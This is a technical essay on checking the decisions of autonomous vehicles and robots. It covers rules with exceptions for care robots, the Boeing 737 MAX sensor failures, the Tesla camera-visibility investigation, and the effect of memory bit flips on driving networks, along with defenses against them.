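Rules without exceptions are too rigid for much of law and ethics. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that briefly drives on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. They also argue that the reason for breaking a rule can matter. A car may exceed the speed limit because it has the limit wrong, or because speeding seems the only way to avoid an accident. A monitor that only compares the car's speed with the limit cannot distinguish these cases. Whether an exception exists is also a question for lawyers. Fisher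 and colleagues report that German law at the time did not allow speeding even in life-threatening situations.

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules include their own exceptions. Philosophers, lawyers, engineers and users work out the rules together in language close to ordinary speech, and software then translates them into logic. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a care-home robot that opens the curtains when a user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves them closed and explains why, unless the user is also highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

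Let C0 be the condition that triggers a rule and O0 the normal obligation. C1 and C2 are the conditions after each "unless", and O1 and O2 are the obligations that go with them. Troquard and colleagues translate the rule into three statements:

- If C0 holds and C1 does not, do O0.
- If C0 and C1 hold and C2 does not, do O1.
- If C0, C1 and C2 all hold, do O2.

At most one of these applies at a time, so a rule cannot trigger two of its own obligations at once. However, each exception takes effect only if all the earlier conditions hold.

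That detail has consequences in the exercise rule that De Sanctis and colleagues wrote for a robot helping diabetic patients in a rehabilitation center. If a patient is not exercising during a training session, the robot shows the next exercise after one minute. There are three exceptions, in this order:

- Unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case the robot encourages the patient.
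- Unless the robot has already encouraged the patient, in which case it asks on its screen how the patient wants to continue.
- Unless the patient has physical problems from the exercises, in which case it announces that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

Working through the translated rule gives these results for a patient who is not exercising:

| Fewer repetitions than expected? | Already encouraged? | Physical problems? | What the robot must do |
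|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | No | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| No | Yes or no | Yes | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| Yes | No | No | Encourage the patient |
| Yes | No | Yes | Encourage the patient |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask the patient how to continue |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |

If a patient stops early because of a painful knee, the robot therefore encourages them first and alerts a nurse only if the problem persists. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would respond in proportion and distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem. They leave severe problems to the robot's main program.

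The second row is harder to defend. If a patient finishes every repetition but hurts a knee doing so, the rule requires the robot to show another exercise without checking the nurse clause. Many people reading the English version would expect the last "unless" to apply to anyone in pain. A separate rule for physical problems would fix this, provided it took priority over the current rule.

### The 2026 enforcement experiment

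De Sanctis and colleagues built a working system that enforces nine such rules. One part converts the robot's sensor data into conditions such as "the patient is not exercising". A rule engine then determines which obligation applies, and another part turns that obligation into tasks, which override the robot's existing plan.

For the main test, the team randomly generated 750 combinations of conditions and worked out in advance which obligations the rules required in each. The system produced the expected obligation every time. The mean delay between a change in conditions and the arrival of the obligation at the robot was 76.1 milliseconds, and the longest was 104. The rule engine took only 1.68 milliseconds of the mean, and passing and processing messages between programs took most of the rest. This delay hardly matters in a care home, but a car traveling at 20 m/s would cover about 1.5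 meters in that time, so the delay would have to fit within the response time ρ of the following-distance rule.

The team also tested how the delay grows with the number of clauses, using 110 artificial rule sets of 20 to 1,200 clauses. The rule engine's time rose roughly with the square of the number of clauses. This is unlikely to be a problem soon, because the engine took around 15 milliseconds on artificial sets about the size of the largest published one they considered, which has 39 rules for a car.

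The expected answers came from the written rules, so the perfect score shows only that the software followed those rules, not that the rules are right. A test in which the robot encouraged a patient with a painful knee would have counted as a success.

The test program simulated the robot's perception and supplied the system with whether the patient had physical problems, so the experiment also does not show that a robot can provide accurate inputs itself. The team demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype could not yet handle time limits such as the one-minute wait.

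Evidence about the content of the rules comes from interviews with four academics. They generally found the rules correct and suggested improvements, including a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness. All four work in areas related to computer science and had published on SLEEC methods, so nurses and patients might have spotted different problems.

### Detectors that learn from past decisions

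Software can also check decisions without a written rule by recording many past decisions and the situations in which the machine made them, learning the usual pattern, and flagging departures from it. The autoencoders that detect unusual engine readings could in principle do this for decisions. Simple statistics can also help. Monitors written in Lola, the language used by Adolf and colleagues, can keep running totals and maximums during a flight, such as the greatest altitude so far, and send an alert when one passes a limit. A drone that normally changes its route twice an hour and suddenly does so twenty times would stand out, even if every new route were legal.

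An anomaly detector can misjudge decisions because it measures only how unusual they are. Swerving across the center line to avoid a child, for example, may be right even though it is rare. If the drivers in the training data usually followed at 15 meters when Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) required 22, the detector would treat the dangerous gap as normal and might flag the safe one.

When unsafe decisions are rare, most alarms can also be false. Suppose, with invented figures, that one decision in 1,000 is unsafe, and that a detector flags 90% of unsafe decisions and 5% of acceptable ones. Out of 100,000 decisions, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Blocking every flagged action would make the machine almost useless. It would be better to use the detector to trigger a closer check or to find situations that no written rule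 covers.

### Missing cases and disagreements about the rules

The most obvious weakness of explicit rules is that they leave some cases out. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) cites Alan Turing's 1950 remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. Its main response is to search for gaps in the rules before the machine goes into use.

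One example is a home-care robot that must call for emergency help when it finds someone on the floor, unless the person does not agree. The exception protects people's right to refuse help. But an unconscious person cannot agree, so the robot would never call for the people who need help most. Rule-checking software can find this error by comparing the rules with the robot's intended capabilities. The corrected exception applies only if the person is responsive.

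After the repair, the robot must also be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognize whether the person responds. Each such exception makes the rule more humane but adds another measurement that can be wrong. Unless somebody has listed emergency help among the robot's purposes, the search cannot reveal that the rules block it. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of deciding when a set of rules is sufficient.

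A system's response to an unforeseen case depends on its default. The system built by De Sanctis and colleagues does nothing when no rule applies, and treats the robot's state as ethically acceptable on the assumption that the rules are complete. It therefore could not distinguish an unforeseen danger from good behavior. Arkin's governor instead blocks an attack unless a rule requires it. That suits a weapon, since wrongly holding fire is usually safer than wrongly firing, but a care robot that did nothing without an explicit instruction could leave someone lying on the floor. People can upload corrected rules to De Sanctis and colleagues' system while the robot is running, which helps once somebody has noticed the gap.

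People also disagree about what the rules should be. One of the four academics regarded the ban on sharing a patient's data without consent as a legal requirement, while two others saw it as protecting the patient's autonomy. The robot would do the same thing under either view, but other choices affect what happens to people. Calinescu and colleagues found that a refusal of help could also prevent the home-care robot from calling for help after a smoke alarm. They resolved this by making the robot respect a refusal for one minute instead of four. The shorter period applies even when there is no fire, so it also gives less weight to the person's wishes in ordinary falls.

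A system can leave some disagreements to the people affected. In an example by Troquard and colleagues, Ana holds number 3 in a post office queue and has said she is willing to give up her turn to blind customers. Luc, who is blind and holds number 5, has asked for priority, so the system calls Luc at Ana's turn and thanks Ana. Nobody has to decide whether everyone should give way. This works when following a preference disadvantages only the person who holds it, but preferences about following distances or no-fly zones also affect other people.

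Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, express SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic to avoid rigid yes-or-no conditions. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true, so a user could be somewhat distressed. This fits the way people talk about distress and avoids a sudden change in the system's behavior at an arbitrary threshold. People still have to agree on how to score distress and how much weight to give it against privacy.

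When stakeholders cannot agree on requirements, Calinescu and colleagues recommend canceling the project. They regard this as a good outcome because it keeps a robot that might violate people's norms out of use. But canceling can also do harm by leaving someone who lives alone without a robot that would have called an ambulance.

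## How sensor and actuator faults trigger, hide or change unsafe decisions

A hardware fault can cause an unsafe decision, hide one, or make a previously safe decision dangerous. If the wildfire drone's GPS receiver drifts, the drone may steer into the no-fly zone, and a monitor that relies on the same receiver may raise no alarm. If the drone's engine weakens, a route that was safe in the morning may be too demanding by the afternoon, even if the GPS position is exact.

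### When a false reading sets off a harmful action

Software that acts on a single sensor's readings also acts on that sensor's errors. This happened in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, which together killed 346 people. Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to improve the aircraft's handling at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. MCAS pushed the nose down when the measured angle was too high, and in both crashes that measurement was wrong. MCAS followed a fixed rule and was not AI, but a learned controller with one faulty input could fail in the same way.

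Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea on October 29, 2018, about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, reconstructed the flight. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. The left sensor read about 21° too high. At one moment it gave 18° nose up while the right sensor gave 3° nose down. The false reading led to the crash in several steps:

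1. The flight recorder logged the 21° difference during the takeoff run, but no cockpit display showed it.
2. Just after liftoff, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall (a loss of lift). The aircraft was in fact flying fast enough. About two minutes later an automatic voice warned of low airspeed while both pilots' displays showed more than 300 knots.
3. When the crew retracted the wing flaps, MCAS became active. It moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
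4. The captain reversed the movement with switches on his control column. This reset MCAS, and because the false reading persisted, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times in just over five minutes. He then handed control to the first officer, and the aircraft crashed about a minute later. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column would have interrupted the nose-down movement, but on this model Boeing had disabled that protection whenever MCAS was active.

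Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in 2019, minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, and killed 157 people. A faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS there too, but investigators disagree about why the sensor failed. Ethiopia's investigators suspected production defects. The US and French agencies said that all the evidence indicated a bird had struck the sensor and that pilot error was also a critical factor, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022) reports that the head of the Ethiopian investigation blamed Boeing for not disclosing problems with MCAS early enough. On the Lion Air aircraft, the most likely cause of the false reading was a repair company's calibration error. Different faults can therefore trigger the same harmful action if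 they produce the same false reading.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an aircraft reaches a dangerous angle on one flight in 100,000 and that a sensor falsely reports one equally often. If MCAS relied on that sensor alone, half of its activations would be false. If it required two sensors to agree, and they failed independently, both would give a false alarm on only one flight in 10 billion. But a single broken sensor could then disable MCAS on a flight that needed it.

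KNKT found that Boeing's safety analysis treated the loss of one sensor and a false reading from the other as independent events, and judged the combination too improbable to matter. But one false reading alone could trigger MCAS. Boeing had also rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so the rules did not require the more rigorous analysis that might have exposed the problem. In choosing this rating, Boeing assumed pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. Its simulator tests did not include an activation that ran to its full limit, and it did not evaluate the combined effect of repeated activations.

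The crash could have been avoided despite the sensor fault. On the previous flight, another crew faced the same fault and switched off the stabilizer's electric control, although they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations to find that solution. Neither the pilots' manual nor their training covered MCAS. The investigators named nine contributing factors (Nuralam, 2019, *KNKT Reveals Factors Contributing to Lion Air Crash*).

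Self-driving cars can also act on false information. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) describe how image software turned an insect on a rear camera into a giant fly that seemed to block the car's surroundings. To measure the effect of such errors, they simulated cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights. They altered the information passed from the perception software to the planner in 9,661 runs and left it unaltered in 8,695.

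Five of the six types of error significantly raised the odds of a collision: missed vehicles, blind regions, errors in direction, nonexistent objects and delayed information. The experiment shows how the planner responds to bad information from any source, but not how often a dirty lens or loose cable would produce each error. The results come from only one type of intersection.

### When the monitor uses the same faulty data

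A position error can also hide a violation. Suppose the wildfire drone's navigation software places it 60 meters outside the no-fly zone, but the position has drifted by 80 meters away from the zone. The drone's true distance from the boundary is:

60 − 80 = −20 meters

The drone is therefore 20 meters inside. A monitor that checks the rule "G (d(t) > 0)" using the same position reports that the drone is complying, with a margin of 60 meters, even if the rule and the software that checks it are both correct.

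Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that traditional safety monitors check a system's decisions but often take the perception software's estimate of the situation for granted. Running the monitor on a separate computer would not reveal a wrong position estimate if both computers relied on it.

One remedy is to add the largest possible position error to the safety margin. Let d̂(t) be the estimated distance from the zone and e(t) an upper limit on the position error at that moment. The rule becomes:

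G (d̂(t) − e(t) > 0)

If the position is wrong by at most e meters, so is the distance to the boundary. If the measured distance minus e is positive, the drone must therefore be outside the zone. In the example, an error limit of 80 meters gives 60 − 80 = −20, so the monitor raises an alarm.

The guarantee fails if the error limit is too low. A drifting receiver might still report an accuracy of 5 meters, so the monitor would calculate a margin of 55 meters and raise no alarm. Basing the limit on something other than the receiver's report is safer. For example, a camera might recognize a landmark and fix the position to within 5 meters. If engineers know that the error can then grow by at most 0.5 meters per second, the limit after 150 seconds is 5 + 0.5 × 150 = 80 meters.

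With an error limit of 80 meters, however, the drone could not use a corridor 150 meters wide between two no-fly zones, because it would have to stay more than 80 meters from both sides. It could check its position against another landmark before entering, which would reduce the limit and allow it to use the corridor.

An error shared by calibration and testing may also have hidden the Lion Air sensor's miscalibration before installation. According to KNKT, the repair company used a test instrument with a switch for relative or absolute measurement. The wrong setting could have miscalibrated the sensor, and the final test would not have detected this if the switch stayed in that position. The company had no written instructions for using the instrument.

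Even a correct safety test can miss a fault if it measures only the final harm. In the intersection simulations, Nascimento and colleagues found that one type of error, linear drift, significantly reduced the smallest distance between cars without significantly increasing the odds of a collision. A test that counted only collisions might have classed this error as harmless. The simulator could measure the reduction because it had the true positions of all the cars. On a real road, a monitor would need a second source of position data to measure it.

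### When a controller compensates for wear

Controllers are designed to correct for disturbances, and this can conceal wear. Suppose a battery-powered drone needs 40% of its motors' original full thrust to hover. As the motors wear, the flight controller raises the throttle to keep the drone in place. If thrust is proportional to throttle, the figures are:

| Full thrust available, compared with new motors | Throttle needed to hover | Spare thrust, compared with full thrust when new |
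|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 60% |
| 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% |
| 40% | 100% | 0% |

The drone hovers equally well in all four cases, so a monitor that checks only its position would not detect a problem. If a gust requires an extra 15% of the original thrust, the drone with 80% of its thrust can respond but the one with 50% cannot. Engineers call this remaining ability to respond control authority. A monitor can detect the loss earlier by comparing the throttle with the level a healthy drone would need.

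The same applies to the wildfire drone's fuel pump. Low fuel pressure would reveal wear in a pump that runs at constant speed. But if a controller speeds up a worn pump to maintain pressure, the pressure stays normal until the pump reaches its maximum speed. The monitor should therefore check the pump's speed or electric current as well.

People can hide a problem in the same way. During the Lion Air flight, the captain controlled the aircraft's altitude by repeatedly reversing the nose-down movement. When he handed over control, he did not tell the first officer how much correction the aircraft needed. KNKT could not establish why, and the airline's procedures did not require him to describe the aircraft's handling.

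The first officer made shorter corrections. Soon after the handover, MCAS acted for eight seconds, and he countered with one second of nose-up adjustment. As more activations followed, he had to pull on the control column with up to 103 pounds of force, well above the regulatory limit of 75, and still could not hold the aircraft level. The silent handover contributed to the problem, but he had also been occupied with a checklist, and his training records already noted difficulty in handling aircraft.

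An automated controller should report how much of its available control it is using when it hands over. If an autopilot is using 90% of its available control to keep an aircraft level, the pilot who takes over is in a very different position than if it were using 10%.

### The Tesla visibility investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's driving software detects when its cameras' view is impaired. The software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer and brake, but a human driver must supervise it. FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced a system for detecting degraded camera performance.

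The investigation is about conditions outside the car, not a hardware fault in the strict sense. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) gives glare, fog and airborne dust as examples and excludes conditions that wipers or headlights can clear. The case is still relevant because poor visibility and a failing camera can have the same effect on the software. For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues put sensor failures and changes in weather or lighting in the same class of threats. Without radar, the car also cannot check the cameras against a different kind of sensor.

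NHTSA has identified nine crashes, including a fatal one in November 2023. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. As in the drone example, the degraded input affected both the driving and the check that should have revealed the problem.

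Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to the company's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which suggests it would not have changed the other six. Tesla also said that gaps in its data and labeling kept it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes these gaps may have led to underreporting, so nine is probably not a reliable measure of how common the problem is.

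NHTSA has also asked how Tesla reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes caused the software to miss more real problems. It also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A monitor that correctly detects a problem can still fail to protect anyone if the driver does not notice the alert. NHTSA says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the software's abilities or that they needed to intervene.

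The agency is investigating these concerns and has not concluded that the software is defective. It opened the case in October 2024 and moved it to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, in March 2026. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and includes six more possible incidents. In August, the agency gave Tesla until September 23 to complete eight of its answers, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The case appears to have remained open, without a recall, in early December. If the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, as E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* explains.

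### When a safe decision becomes unsafe

A fault can also make a decision dangerous by reducing what the machine can do. Under the following-distance formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, two cars traveling at 20 m/s needed a gap of 22.0 meters when the rear car could brake at 6 m/s².

Suppose wear reduces the rear car's braking to 4 m/s² and everything else stays the same. After the response time, the car is traveling at 21 m/s and needs 441 / 8 = 55.1 meters to stop, compared with 36.75 meters before. The minimum gap becomes:

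10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 meters

A car following at 30 meters was safe with its original brakes but is now more than 10 meters too close:

| | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safe gap | 22.0 m | 40.4 m |
| Margin at a 30-meter gap | 8.0 m to spare | 10.4 m too short |
| Result if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² | No collision | Collision at about 9 m/s (33 km/h) |

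A monitor that still uses a braking deceleration of 6 m/s² would approve the 30-meter gap. The measured distance could be perfectly accurate, so adding an error margin to it would not address the problem. The monitor needs an up-to-date estimate of the car's braking ability.

A monitor could also use the formula in reverse to calculate how hard the rear car must be able to brake, then compare that with the estimated condition of its brakes. At a 30-meter gap, the car must be able to brake at about 4.9 m/s² or harder. If the brakes are too weak, the car could leave a larger gap or slow down. With braking of 4 m/s², a 30-meter gap would be safe if both cars traveled at about 16.6 m/s instead of 20.

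Brake condition is hard to estimate because normal driving rarely tests the brakes' limit. A car with worn brakes can still slow at 2 m/s² if its controller applies more pressure, so an ordinary stop may seem normal. Comparing brake pressure with the resulting deceleration would reveal more, but a heavy load or a downhill slope can also change that relationship. A monitor would have to account for load and slope before attributing a change to the brakes.

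Reduced sensor range has a similar effect. With healthy brakes and the same response time, a car traveling at 20 m/s needs 47 meters to stop. If fog prevents its cameras from recognizing a stationary vehicle more than 40 meters away, the car may not stop in time. It would have to slow to about 18 m/s, even if the speed limit and its previous plan allowed 20. NHTSA asks Tesla for the greatest distances at which the software can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. A speed rule could use these distances to adjust the car's speed to current visibility.

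Faults can also make an unusual action more acceptable. Landing in a farmer's field would normally be a poor choice for the wildfire drone, but it may be the safest one if the engine is about to fail. A monitor that ignores the engine's condition could approve the flight home and reject the landing.

### When a fault is mistaken for something else

A system or its operators can detect a problem but misidentify its cause. MCAS treated a faulty sensor reading as a dangerous flight condition. The warnings pointed maintenance staff to the aircraft's airspeed and altitude systems rather than the sensor.

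The trouble began with the aircraft's original left angle-of-attack sensor, which investigators later found became unreliable in the cold. On October 26, 2018, three days before the crash, warnings about speed and altitude appeared on the captain's display as the aircraft arrived in Manado, Indonesia. The sensor worked normally on a short, relatively low flight to Lombok and back, but the warnings returned on a later flight to Manado.

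A ground test pointed to the angle-of-attack signal, but the engineer had no spare sensor. After he reset the circuit breakers, the systems passed their tests. The warnings returned on the next flight. The fault was intermittent, so a successful test on the ground did not show that it was gone.

Maintenance staff in Denpasar replaced the sensor on October 28, but the replacement had the 21° error. It caused new warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. KNKT found that the maintenance instructions for those warnings required leak tests of the tubes used to measure air pressure and a visual inspection of the angle-of-attack sensors. They did not require a check of the angles that the sensors reported, so following them could not have revealed the error.

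A more specific warning, "AOA DISAGREE", would have led staff to instructions that included this check. Boeing's certified design called for the warning on every aircraft, but the installed software omitted it on aircraft without an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered the omission after the aircraft entered service, decided it was not a safety issue, and planned to correct it in the next display software update. KNKT concluded that the missing warning contributed to the engineers' failure to fix the sensor problem.

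The opposite mistake is to treat a harmful event as a technical problem. If a delivery robot's wheel presses against a person's foot, the wheel slows and the motor draws more current, much as they would if a bearing were dirty. A controller that compensates for friction would push harder. Motor readings alone cannot distinguish the two causes, but a camera or contact sensor might. The robot should stop until it has that information, because a short delay is far less serious than an injury.

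NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) describes a separate investigation into possible traffic violations by cars using Tesla's software. The agency is examining whether the software can detect traffic signals and respond to them correctly. A car that runs a red light may have failed to detect the light, or detected it and chosen the wrong action. Better cameras might solve the first problem but not the second. To tell them apart, investigators need a record of the perception software's output as well as the car's actions.

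## Computer faults that alter driving and robot decisions

A faulty computer can make a wrong decision even when the sensors give it correct information. In a car that drives with a neural network, for example, a bit flip in the memory that holds the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can change the steering.

### How one bit reaches the steering

Many networks store each weight as 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent E and 23 for a fraction M. The size of the weight is:

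2^(E − 127) × (1 + M / 2^23)

The exponent sets the scale of the number and the fraction adds the detail. A weight of 0.5 has E = 126 and M = 0. A single bit flip changes it as follows:

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

Most trained weights are close to zero, so their highest exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^128. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, so one enormous weight can dominate the sum.

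In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) tested how bit faults affect networks that detect objects in street scenes and other images. Changes to the fraction bits had no relevant effect. In one test, the team fixed a single random bit at 1 while a network processed a 126-frame video. About 3% of such faults in the weights created a false object that persisted from frame to frame, but the share was 96% when the fault hit the highest exponent bit. A random fault hits that bit one time in 32, and 96% / 32 = 3%, so that bit accounts for practically all of these false objects.

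In the driver-assistance system OpenPilot, a neural network turns camera images and other sensor data into estimates of the lane, the vehicle ahead and the path to follow. Planning software converts these estimates into steering and speed commands. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, point out that the network's last layers compute distances and speeds directly, with no step that would mask a distorted value. The car then follows the resulting wrong path just as it would follow a correct one.

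Although a cosmic ray strike is a transient fault, a weight it corrupts stays wrong until something reloads it. An error in an intermediate result normally disappears when the network processes the next camera frame. At 30 frames per second, the network would use the wrong weight 300 times in ten seconds. Software that tracks objects can ignore a false car that appears in one frame, but it will probably accept one that appears in every frame.

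### Why error-correcting memory repairs one flip but not two

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. The common type typically adds 8 check bits to each 64-bit word, which costs 12.5% more memory. A miniature version would store a single bit as four copies, so that only 0000 and 1111 are valid. Suppose the memory holds 0000:

- After one flip it might read 0001. The nearest valid pattern is 0000, so the memory restores it.
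- After two flips it might read 0011, which is equally close to both valid patterns. The memory can report an error but cannot repair it.
- After three flips it might read 0111. The memory "corrects" this to 1111, which is wrong, and the result is silent data corruption.

Real codes achieve the same thing with fewer check bits, by ensuring that any two valid words differ in at least four places.

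The memory therefore cannot correct two flipped bits in one word, but it can report them. The car's software can respond by reloading the weights from storage or asking the driver to take over. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that error-correcting memory does not protect the processor's own registers and cache, which hold the data it is working on.

### DriveFI and the search for dangerous faults

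Most random faults do no harm, so testers need a way to find the few that do. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, built an early tool for this, called DriveFI, and tried it on driving software from Nvidia and Baidu. They measured safety as a margin:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if δ is positive without the fault and zero or negative with it. DriveFI used a probabilistic model of the driving software to estimate δ after each possible fault, which is much faster than simulating the whole drive.

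The team listed 98,400 faults, each forcing an output of part of the software to its minimum or maximum. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days. DriveFI picked out 561 as critical in under four hours, and 460 of these produced safety hazards. The hazards came from only 68 of 7,200 scenes. In one example, a car on a highway had a margin of 2 meters after another car cut in. A fault then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and even full braking could no longer prevent a crash.

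By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards. About 7% crashed or froze the software, and about 2% silently changed a driving command, but the car recovered each time. Jha and colleagues say this is because the software recalculates its commands many times a second, its filters smooth out sudden changes, and the car has room to spare in most scenes. Zero hazards in 5,000 trials is still compatible with a true hazard rate of up to about 0.06% per fault, which could matter across a large fleet.

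### The 2026 OpenPilot experiment

DriveFI mostly corrupted the values that pass between parts of the software. Zhao and colleagues corrupted the network's weights and ran OpenPilot in the CARLA driving simulator to see where the car would go. Each run began with the car traveling at 35 mph, 50 meters behind another vehicle, and lasted up to 60 seconds. In the four scenarios, the car followed a curve, slowed for an intersection, stopped for an obstacle, or encountered another vehicle cutting in.

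They chose two bits to flip in three steps:

1. They ranked the weights by their influence on the predicted path and kept the top 100.
2. They flipped candidate bits in these weights one at a time and kept the flip that pushed the path furthest in a chosen direction, such as faster or to the left.
3. They repeated the search with that flip in place to find the second bit.

A separate program timed the bit flips. It triggered those that caused acceleration when the car was close to the vehicle ahead and gaining on it, and those that caused steering when the car was near the edge of its lane.

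| Bits flipped | Timing | Following-distance hazard | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Risky moment | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Searched | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Searched | Risky moment | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Which bits were flipped mattered far more than when. Random flips caused no more lane departures than running without faults, while flips chosen by search caused them in most runs, even at a random time. Flips chosen to steer the car right made it leave its lane in every run. The first hazard came after 1.3 seconds on average, which would leave a supervising driver little time to react.

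In a smaller test on a newer version of OpenPilot, which has a redesigned network and 16-bit weights, 35% of runs had following-distance hazards and 50% had lane departures. The weakness therefore affects more than one version.

The gap between random and searched flips comes partly from how the team set up the comparison. The random runs flipped only sign bits, whereas the search could also flip exponent bits. If two flips each hit a random bit in a 32-bit weight, at least one would hit the highest exponent bit about 6% of the time. The 0.5% figure may therefore understate the harm from random double flips.

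The team studied double flips because common error-correcting memory cannot repair them. But the memory can repair both flips if they fall in separate words, and the search as the team describes it does not require them to fall in the same word.

### From a worst case to a failure rate

A worst-case search shows how bad a fault can be, but not how often such a fault occurs. For accidental faults, the rate of harm is roughly:

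hazards per hour = flips per hour × share of flips that cause a hazard

The search is designed to maximize the second factor and does not measure the first. The 42.25% is the chance of a hazard once the worst bits have flipped at a bad moment. Zhao and colleagues put the number of possible double flips in a modern driver-assistance system at more than 53 billion, so a random double flip would rarely hit the pair their search selected. An attacker who corrupted a car's memory could choose the bits, so the worst case matters more for security than for accidental faults.

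Field data on the first factor are scarce. *Single Event Upset*, a page from the Belgian space-weather center SIDC, quotes an estimate of about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025. Radiation at cruising altitude was nearly ten times its normal level at the time, so the rate on an ordinary flight might be about 6 errors per hour per gigabyte.

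A network with 10 million weights of 32 bits each fills 0.04 gigabytes. At 6 errors per hour per gigabyte, it would have about 0.24 bit flips an hour. One flip in 32 would change a weight's highest exponent bit, or about one every 130 hours without error correction. Error-correcting memory would repair nearly all of these flips, because most would be isolated. The rate for a car should be far lower, since the atmosphere absorbs most of this radiation before it reaches the ground. However, this estimate leaves out flips caused by low voltage and failing chips.

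Better figures may already exist in aircraft logs. Daniels, who helped write the landing-gear software for the Airbus A380, recalls that it counted every data corruption it found. He suspects that such corruptions occur quite often at cruising altitude.

### Defenses and what they miss

Duplicated execution runs the same calculation twice on separate hardware and compares the results. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan et al., 2026), a paper on robots that run on unreliable low-voltage chips, reports that autonomous vehicles widely use this method. A mismatch reveals an error but not which copy is right. A vote among three copies can identify the correct result, but this requires three times the computation of a single run.

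Limits on activation values work because the numbers inside a working network stay within a known range, which engineers first record during normal operation. A small circuit then compares each result with the limit and replaces anything outside it with zero. Zero is usually wrong too, but it does much less damage than a very large value such as 10^38.

Checksums use a property of matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a network's work. Suppose the inputs form a matrix A, the weights form a matrix B, and the computer calculates C = A × B:

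| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these sums by B gives 62 and 72, which match the column sums of C, as they should. If a bit flip changed the 50 to 114, the second column would add up to 136 instead of 72. A similar check on the rows would show that the error is in the second row. Together the two checks locate the wrong number, and subtracting the difference of 64 corrects it.

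These checks miss a weight that was already wrong before the computer calculated the checksums, because both sides of the comparison would use the same wrong weight. The checks can catch this error if the computer calculates the weights' row sums when the network first loads and keeps them.

| Defense | Extra cost | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | About 12.5% more memory | One or two flips per word; it repairs one | Errors in the processor's calculations |
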